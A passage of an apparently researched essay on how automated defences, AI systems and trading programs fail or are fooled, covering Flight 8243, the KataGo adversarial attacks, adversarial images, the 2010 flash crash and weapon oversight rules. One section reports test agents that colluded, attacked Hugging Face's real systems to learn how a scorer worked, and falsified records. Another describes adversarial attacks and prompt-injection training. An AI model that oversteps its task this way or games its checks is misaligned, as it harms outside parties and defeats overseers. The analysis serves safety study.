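The technical inquiry has been more cautious than the politicians. In December 2025, two months after Putin's admission, Kazakhstan's interim report attributed the damage to what were presumably warhead fragments but did not establish where they came from (TRT World, 2025). Examiners found no traces of explosive on the fragments (The Astana Times, *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*, 2025). The commission includes Russian and Azerbaijani representatives, which may explain some of its caution. In March 2026 Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister expected final conclusions within months (The Astana Times,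 *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*, 2026), but no final report seems to have followed.

It is now almost certain that a Russian missile hit the airliner, but the role of the jamming is much less clear. Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny* says that Russian electronic warfare completely disabled the aircraft's communications. That cannot be literally true, because the pilots kept talking to air traffic controllers after the strike. Jamming did deprive the aircraft of its GPS position, which airliners broadcast to other aircraft and the ground, and the plane disappeared from public tracking sites.

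An airliner's transponder, however, answers radar queries without GPS, so losing satellite navigation would not by itself have stopped the plane from identifying itself. The jamming may have kept the plane near the batteries by making the approach in fog longer and more difficult, but investigators have published nothing about what the Pantsir crew saw on its screen or whether the system fired automatically. In July 2025 an Azerbaijani news site published a statement attributed to the battery's commander, who described poor communications, fog and an order from above to fire. Nobody has verified the statement, but if it is genuine, people ordered the shot, as on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*.

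Aliyev also criticised Russia for not closing the airspace before the plane arrived. Closing it would have protected the passengers whatever caused the misidentification, even if the crew at the battery had misread a screen.

Ukrainian drones gave Russian crews a reason to expect an attack, but the interference came from the Russian defenders. Flight 8243 is therefore evidence of what an opponent can cause by making a defender jam and shoot in airspace that airliners use, but not that the opponent deceived the defence.

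### Enemy deception and friendly fire

No public investigation has confirmed that an enemy has ever used false signals to make an automated defence fire on its own side. In the nearest cases, the *Missouri*'s decoy was American, as were the radars that probably produced the false track of 2003. The Il-20 was a real aircraft with a real radar echo, and the only known jamming of flight 8243 was Russian.

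Armed forces keep such flaws secret, and an enemy who exploited one might keep quiet in order to use it again, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be in a field with open records. Neither side's secrecy would be perfect, though. Friendly-fire inquiries leak, and in 2011 Iran was eager to claim an electronic victory, whether or not the claim was true.

Such cases are probably rare, since a friendly aircraft would have to be in the right place at the right time, whereas jamming IFF doesn't depend on such timing.

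A successful deception might also pass for an ordinary mistake. The crew would see a normal hostile track, and investigators would conclude that the system had misclassified a friend and recommend better training. Telling the two apart requires a recording of the raw signals the radar received. After the F-18 was shot down in 2003, investigators did not even have the battalion's ordinary data recordings.

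## Experiments and incidents in software: games, image recognition, markets and AI agents

Researchers can rerun software to find out what fooled it, but nobody can do this for the night of the F-18's loss because there are no recordings. They can play one opponent against the same unchanged program a thousand times, and stock exchanges and AI companies keep detailed logs of what their systems do. But board games, road signs and share prices are very different from air defence, and how much carries over varies from case to case.

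### Training an opponent for KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player who completely surrounds a group of the other's stones removes it from the board. KataGo, published in 2019, learned by playing against itself and became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

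In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. A program trained to make one particular system fail is called an adversarial policy.

The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn from its defeats, then trained a new program to beat it. The attacking side could give the frozen network any position and see its response, but could not inspect its inner workings. The new program started with random moves. A self-playing program learns from both sides' moves, but this one learned only from its own, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they gave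 it a stronger version to play, and eventually they let KataGo search more deeply.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

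The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the corrected program playing without search, and 95.7% when the program searched with 4,096 visits per move. Against the original program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, it won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

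### Winning without playing well

Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats every human. This is possible because the attacker has learned one weakness of one opponent and is otherwise a poor player.

For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often did not fall until one move before it lost the ring. An operator who relied on the estimate to decide when to intervene would have intervened too late.

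The likely cause is that KataGo trained by playing against copies of itself. If no copy tried to surround a ring, this training would not have taught the network to defend one. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness. Those players had not exposed it because they were trying to play good Go.

The trick also worked for a human player and against other Go programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Although it loses to amateurs, the trained attacker, unchanged, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against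 ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played.

KataGo resembles an automated defence in that many owners run the same fixed program and an opponent can study a copy. But KataGo's attacker could legally place a stone on almost any empty point, whereas an aircraft can fly only at physically possible courses and speeds. The attacker also wanted only to win, which corresponds to getting a missile through a defence, not to making a battery shoot at its own side.

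### Repairs and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

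Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's method, which by then used more positions. The second was nine rounds of training, in which the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this design might explain why it misjudged large rings.

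In each case they trained new attackers against the finished defence:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
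| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from capturing one in return.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker from outside the arms race was nearly useless once the defender searched 4,096 positions, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much as training the defender. People can hardly tell the rings apart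 and can defend against them all with the same simple advice, but the program seemed to treat each variation as unfamiliar.

Newer work also found that programs remained vulnerable, though some were harder to exploit. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used the ring attacker to test a network that mixes the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a two-player fighting game, where training against a varied population of opponents usually made programs harder to exploit than training a single player. A newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every program more than half the time, and human players beat them fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks.

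The exception is *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes training an attacking language model and several defending ones together. The attacker tried to make the defenders follow planted instructions, and switched approach each time they learned to resist one. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside their training rose fairly steadily, and they did better than models trained against other kinds of attacker. This supports the idea that a rich enough supply of attacks can help. But the reported gain is an average over a set of tests, which is an easier standard than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished model.

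### Images that fool machines

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune created images to fool a classifier, a program that labels pictures. They generated patterns, kept the ones the classifier was most confident about, altered them slightly and repeated the process. The results looked like static or wallpaper to people, but the classifier labelled them as everyday objects and animals, sometimes with more than 99% confidence.

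They also tried to fix this by training the network to recognise such images as a separate category, then attacked it again. With handwritten digits, the retrained network was as easy to fool as before. With photographs, the network's median confidence in its classifications of fooling images fell from 88% to 12%.

In those digital attacks, the researchers controlled the exact values the software received. An enemy can rarely do that to a weapon's camera. He has to put a real object in front of it, and the light, distance and angle will change. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that a physical object could still fool a classifier. They printed a toy turtle with a carefully designed surface, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. EFF, an American digital-rights group, cited the turtle that year in a white paper for defence officials. The paper urged armed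 forces to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could influence the input. It also warned that a classifier shown something entirely new usually cannot detect that the input is unfamiliar.

Two studies from 2018 on stop signs allow a comparison between indoor and outdoor results. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a sign to make a classifier read it as a different one. Dawn Song and colleagues used stickers or a printed poster to hide the sign from detectors, and tried the poster designed for one detector, YOLOv2, on another, Faster R-CNN:

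| Attack | Frames fooled indoors | Frames fooled outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers against a classifier | 100% | 84.8% |
| Poster against YOLOv2 | More than 85% | 72.5% |
| Stickers against YOLOv2 | More than 85% | 63.5% |
| YOLOv2's poster against Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Every attack lost strength outdoors, and the one aimed at an unfamiliar detector lost more than half. The percentage of video frames in which an attack succeeds also overstates the danger to a complete vehicle, which needs to detect a sign clearly only once. If a detector misses a sign in 63.5% of frames, and the misses are independent, it will miss the sign in ten consecutive frames only about 1% of the time. The true figure will be higher because the same angle and light persist from frame to frame, so real misses are not independent.

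Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, but success across all the cars was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars remember a sign after detecting it once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed continuously. This memory does not help against an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since one success may be enough. An air defence system that maintains a track between radar echoes has a similar asymmetry, and seeing a false sign is the error that resembles firing at the wrong target.

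Drones have had less testing. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues made cars harder for software to detect from above by putting printed patterns on or near them, though light, weather and distance complicated the attack. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested camera drones that automatically follow a person, including commercial models. An umbrella with a printed pattern drew the drones close enough for someone to catch them or make them crash.

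Patriot and Aegis classify radar tracks by written rules, so these results do not apply to them directly. The results are more relevant to the attack drones in Ukraine, whose software follows a target's image after the pilot loses the link. Those drones close in within seconds, so an opponent has little opportunity to prepare a pattern for a particular angle.

Defences for image software have improved slowly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robustness scores on popular leaderboards have levelled off. One method it proposes makes software resist most small changes to an image rather than all of them. This is a sensible target for glare or dirt on a lens, but it is less reassuring against an opponent who is looking for the changes that still cause errors.

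### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and largely recovered within half an hour. Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were becoming scarce by mid-afternoon. He was a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which investigated the crash with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

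A large investor then started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It therefore sold faster as trading increased. The rule relied on heavy trading being a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

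Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much at any moment. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other. The main events, in New York time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The sell program starts |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The E-mini price falls by about 3% |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts |
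| 2.45.28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2.51 | The sell program ends |
| About 3.00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

In those 14 seconds the fast traders bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Yet for 27,000 contracts of trading, the 9% rule requires about 2,400 more sales, twelve times their net purchases. Each program was following its own instructions, but together they produced a large volume of trading with almost no real demand behind it, too quickly for anyone to work out what was happening.

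The E-mini recovered after the pause, but a second crisis followed in individual shares. Many automated trading systems had switched off in response to abnormal prices, and with so few offers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

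### Who caused the crash

The official findings, published on 30 September 2010, gave the sell program a central role, though Chilton said that "there was no one culprit". The Chicago exchange that ran E-mini trading objected the next day. The program's sales were less than 9% of the volume while it ran, and more than half of them were made as prices recovered. This timing limits how much the program could have contributed to the crash, but does not rule out a contribution, because it had already sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause.

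In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. Traders also call this spoofing, though the false signal is a sell order rather than a radio transmission. According to the CFTC, his orders on 6 May 2010 at times made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market and helped to unbalance it. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year's home confinement.

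His conviction for deceiving the market does not show that he caused the crash. He stopped placing the false orders at about 2.40, several minutes before the worst of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the trading in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and found it implausible that his spoofing was the cause. They blamed nervous market conditions and the clumsy sell program. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded the same year that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

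EFF describes Sarao as a "point and click" trader who interacted with much larger automated systems. This understates his own automation, since prosecutors said he used a customised program. On most readings, though, his deception was at most one contribution to a failure that other trading programs and a nervous market could have produced without him.

The crash is the best-recorded case relevant to weapons in which automated systems with different owners and hidden rules reacted to each other faster than people could act. The analogy is limited because few of the traders wanted the market to fail. EFF adds that people can usually undo a cascading failure in finance. Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, which is not possible with a missile strike.

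### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on exercises in breaking into software. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some of the exercises impossible. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

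OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the messages and on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned.

Much of the attack on Hugging Face surprised its investigators. Before starting, Ajeya Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers to their exercises, she wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In fact the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the approved way, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.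 The mistaken belief began with a reading of the test's documentation and spread through the group, leading hundreds of agents to attack the company.

The agents also divided the work among themselves. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those issued on the message board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them took part.

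Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time. They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, since the agents never achieved their main aim of fooling the scorer during the period under investigation. The failure was emergent, in that testing each agent alone would not have revealed what 700 would do once they could talk to each other. The test's designers had assumed that the agents had no way to communicate.

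Scharre was concerned about flaws that identical weapons share from the start, whereas this error spread through messages in which a few agents persuaded the rest. Drones that share targets over a radio network could spread an error in the same way, and a drone that had classified a vehicle correctly might replace its own classification with the group's. Nobody has published a case of this happening in combat.

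No opponent provoked the agents, so the incident belongs with the failures that arise inside a system. The comparison with weapons is also loose because these were language models in a test of hacking skill, with safeguards that have no direct counterpart in an air defence. Few incidents have left so many records, but the evidence still has gaps. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began.

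### How many tries an attacker gets

The systems in these cases performed well on average but could still fail badly. KataGo was far better than any human player, yet it lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Greater skill did not remove this weakness, and more search only reduced it. The market had absorbed large sales before the 2010 crash, and the stop-sign detectors that failed against a poster could recognise ordinary signs.

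The experiments probably exaggerate how easily an enemy could find such a weakness, because the researchers could try as often as they liked. Training Wang and colleagues' ring attacker took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for more than six years. If one attempt in a thousand finds a flaw, an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding it, while one who can make only ten has a 1% chance. An air force probing a live missile battery can make closer to ten attempts, since each one risks an aircraft and shows the defenders what it is trying.

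However, an opponent who captures or buys a copy of a system can practise against it. The Go player who learned the ring attack from game records shows that an opponent may not even need the same model. Simple weaknesses are even easier to find, and Russian units discovered the Excalibur shell's weakness while Ukraine was firing the shells at them.

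## Tests, rules and redesign: what has been tried and how well it works

Commanders, engineers and diplomats have tried to stop automated defences from hitting the wrong target by changing who may fire, how crews train, how weapons are tested and where they may operate. There is good evidence of how well these remedies work for only a few of them, and most reduce protection against real attacks.

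### Patriot after 2003

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. According to Hawley, after the loss of the F-18 the Air Force, which controls the Army's Patriot units in wartime, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it had specifically approved the target. That rule might have saved the Tornado, because the battery that shot it down was relying on its right of self-defence. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can request and receive approval. Hawley thinks the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and he credits luck for the fact that no more ballistic missiles came. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, so the rule was never really tested. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot engagements in 2017.

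A coalition would have to fly about 61,500 times without a loss to friendly fire to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk had fallen below the 2003 rate of one loss in 20,500 flights. Those flights would also have to pass as many batteries, under as much threat, as in 2003.

How cautious a battery ought to be depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Suppose a crew believes with probability *P* that a track is a missile, which will kill *H* people if nobody stops it. Otherwise the track is a friendly aircraft carrying *F* people. If a shot always hits, firing costs (1 − *P*)*F* lives on average and holding fire costs *PH*, so firing is the better choice when

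*P* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

The Tornado carried two people, and the Scud that got through at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28. With those numbers, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths should fire if it is more than about 7% sure that the track is a missile. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, like the one the *Vincennes* shot down, the threshold rises to 91%. The calculation leaves out factors such as the chance that the interceptor misses and the effect on pilots who stop trusting the batteries below them. Still, no single threshold can suit both an air base under missile attack and a sea lane with many airliners overhead.

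The Army also made more modest changes, adding a further check on firing decisions, putting incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and teaching crews to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But the courses hardly got longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when the test departed from its script and crews met something new. Hawley gives no counts, so his account can't show whether such incidents became rarer. The Pentagon's operational test office reported in the early 2010s that training had not prepared Patriot crews for complex engagements.

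Hawley argues that rote drills make a crew brittle in the same way as the software it supervises. His remedy is practice on hard cases to teach operators when to trust the system. That takes time, so the Army would have to keep soldiers in the job longer, which its normal personnel practices discourage.

US forces also replaced the encrypted IFF mode that had performed so badly in 2003 with a newer one, Mode 5. A better code doesn't help an aircraft whose transponder has lost power or a ship that, like the *Gettysburg*, sometimes fails to display the replies. Engineers could also stop the classification software from counting a missing reply as a sign of a missile, which would make IFF an independent check. But real missiles don't reply either, so the software would lose a clue and might take longer to recognise some of them.

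### What a passed test is worth

In a scripted trial, planners set the targets' courses, speeds and timing beforehand. They can repeat the trial exactly to check that a new version of the software still does what the old one did. A pass shows that the system works under those conditions, but planners can include only the dangers they have thought of.

Free play gives the attacking team an objective, such as reaching the defended base, and lets it choose its own tactics. This is the better way to find failures nobody has listed, but it measures their frequency poorly because every run is different and a force can run only a few. The attacking team can use only the equipment it owns, may not endanger real aircraft, and often can't jam freely near civilian airports. Jamming greatly increased simulated friendly fire in the Green Flag exercise, so a trial without hostile action can badly understate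 the danger.

Simulation can supply many more trials, but it would have produced the false tracks of 2003 only if the programmers had modelled how closely packed Patriot radars interfere with one another. Engineers can also train an adversarial policy against a simulated copy of the defence, as the researchers did with KataGo, but this takes a lot of computing, and a repaired system may still lose to a new attacker. A trained attacker can use only the moves the simulator allows, so it may miss a trick that depends on a physical detail of the real radar.

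A secret enemy technique can escape all of these methods for the same reason. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a defence has a particular kind of flaw, and a 50% chance that their trials would include the conditions that expose it. If the defence passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 18%. The general formula is

π(1 − *q*) / (1 − π*q*)

where π is the chance of a flaw before the test and *q* is the chance that the test includes the right conditions. When the enemy has invented something the testers have never imagined, *q* is close to zero and the chance of a flaw stays at 30%, however many trials the system passes. Free play and trained attackers are worth their cost mainly because they raise *q*, since they might hit on the same idea independently.

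Testing also has to continue after a weapon enters service. Excalibur's hit rate collapsed within about six weeks of its first use in Ukraine, faster than most armed forces can organise a trial. Yet in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its former size, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The office exists to check the services' claims about their weapons, so shrinking it leaves more of that judgement to the services, which want the weapons, though nobody has yet measured the effect of the cut.

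A congressional audit suggests that monitoring after deployment is weak as well. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was deployed. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and many were not weapons.

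### Monitors that force a fallback

Engineers who can't verify a complex program can run a simple one, called a monitor, beside it. The monitor checks a few conditions that people can fully understand. If a condition fails, the monitor switches control to a basic routine that engineers have already proved safe.

The best evidence that this works comes from the F-16 fighter. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system that compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

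The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A jet descending at speed *v* that needs time *τ* to roll upright, and can then accelerate upwards at *a*, loses about *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* of height. At 100 metres a second, with one second to roll and a net upward acceleration of 39 metres per second squared, it loses about 230 metres. A monitor that acts below that height will be too late to prevent a crash, and one that acts far above it will keep interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

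A missile battery has no action that is nearly always safe, as pulling up is for an F-16. A monitor can still catch some specific errors. In 2003 officers spared the second F-18 by checking its flight data, which a computer could have done in a fraction of a second. For a battery that is supposed to fire only at ballistic missiles, a rule that blocks any shot at a target flying no faster than an aircraft would be simple to write and test. The rule would not stop a shot at a false track that has a missile's speed, and it would not suit a battery that also has to stop cruise missiles, many of which fly at about the speed of an airliner.

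An opponent who learns what triggers a system's fallback can trigger it deliberately. If a battery holds fire whenever IFF stops working, he can jam IFF just before he attacks. If it switches to automatic when it loses contact with headquarters, he can cut the link to put it in that more dangerous mode. Designers can make the trigger depend on several signals that are hard to fake together, or keep it secret, though secrecy also keeps allied pilots from knowing how a battery will behave. Fallbacks can also do harm when no one triggers them on purpose, as in the 2010 market crash, when many trading programs shut down just as sellers needed buyers.

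### Limits on what a weapon may do

A commander can limit the damage from a failure without knowing its cause. Consider a drone that searches for vehicles on its own. If it watches a strip of width *w*, flies at speed *v* for time *t*, and mistakes a share *p* of the friendly vehicles it passes, then the expected number of wrong attacks is

*d* × *w* × *v* × *t* × *p*

where *d* is the number of friendly vehicles per square kilometre. With a strip one kilometre wide, a speed of 100 kilometres an hour and a two-hour flight, the drone covers 200 square kilometres. If there is one friendly vehicle in every 50 square kilometres and the drone mistakes 5% of them, it will make 0.2 wrong attacks on average per flight. Cutting the flight to half an hour reduces that to 0.05, whatever makes the software fail. It also cuts the number of enemy vehicles the drone finds to a quarter.

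Every limit has a drawback of this kind, and an opponent who learns of the limit can plan around it. The last column below lists possibilities inferred from each design, not recorded attacks.

| Limit | Harm it can prevent | What it costs | How an opponent could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks on friends outside the boundary | Enemies beyond the boundary escape | Feed the weapon a false position |
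| Time | A long run of errors | Gaps in protection | Wait until the period ends |
| Target type | Shots at aircraft when only missiles qualify | Threats not on the list get through | Imitate an excluded type |
| Number of shots | A whole magazine fired in error | Less protection against a large raid | Use up the allowance with cheap decoys |
| Approval for each shot | Errors a person can recognise | Seconds for every target | Send many objects at once |

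An area limit is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its position. If false GPS signals misled a drone as they misled the crew of the *White Rose of Drachs*, it could leave its permitted zone while its software recorded that it was inside. A time limit that runs on the weapon's own clock is much harder to defeat with false signals.

Limits on target type can be hard to define. A Pentagon directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. If it may, an operator who selects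 one formation is allowing the swarm to attack any tank that the software identifies as having belonged to it.

Approving each shot takes time, and more targets take longer. Suppose anti-ship missiles appear 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, and if the ship has to fire at least 40 seconds before they hit, its crew has 60 seconds to decide. At 15 seconds a decision, one officer can approve four shots, so if eight missiles arrive together, four will get through to the ship's last-ditch guns. A staged rule would let the officer approve the first shot, or a whole group of tracks, and leave the rest to the computer. That restores the speed, but one mistaken approval then covers every target in the group. If a tired or misled officer approves nearly everything, as experiments on automation bias suggest some will, the approval step delays firing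 and adds little protection.

Suppliers can also try to set limits by contract, but these last only as long as the customer accepts them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

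### Halts, and the missing referee

Stock exchanges have the most developed system of emergency stops, which US regulators strengthened after the 2010 crash. All US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A 7% fall triggered a pause four times in March 2020, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. That is encouraging, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

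In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market twice in four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors who saw a halt approaching rushed to sell before trading stopped. If so, the rule made the sharp falls it was meant to prevent more likely, because investors knew what would trigger it.

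An exchange can halt trading for buyers and sellers at the same moment because every order passes through its computers. In war, no institution controls both sides' weapons, so one side can stop only its own fire, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003. That is safe only if the enemy isn't attacking. Two governments could agree in advance on a signal to stop, but each would need to trust the other to obey it, and the order would have to reach automated units whose radio links the fighting may have cut.

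### The Pentagon's directive

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. It was the first detailed American policy on autonomous weapons, and its stated purposes included limiting failures that could lead to unintended engagements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop. A project had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

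The 2023 revision kept this approach. It requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Testers must check the software again after changes. These requirements are well suited to the failures in Iraq and Ukraine, but the directive sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials, so programmes can satisfy it with very different amounts of evidence. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review, although such systems caused most of the accidents described here.

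Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to coordinate reviews, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) recommended transparent reviews and sparing use of waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

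Outsiders can't tell whether the review has stopped any dangerous projects or approved everything. When a reporter asked about it, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The closest thing to a track record comes from an older rule. Hawley writes that for about 20 years air defences had to remain under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In his experience, the rule had little effect on how the Army built or used them, and officials considered it met even if a person was doing little more than sitting at the console. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition either. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends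 on the situation. That is a fair reason, but the vagueness also makes it hard for a system to fall short of the standard.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to produce a first update to the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated text appears to have become public by early December. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several earlier oversight requirements, so the new text may well be looser.

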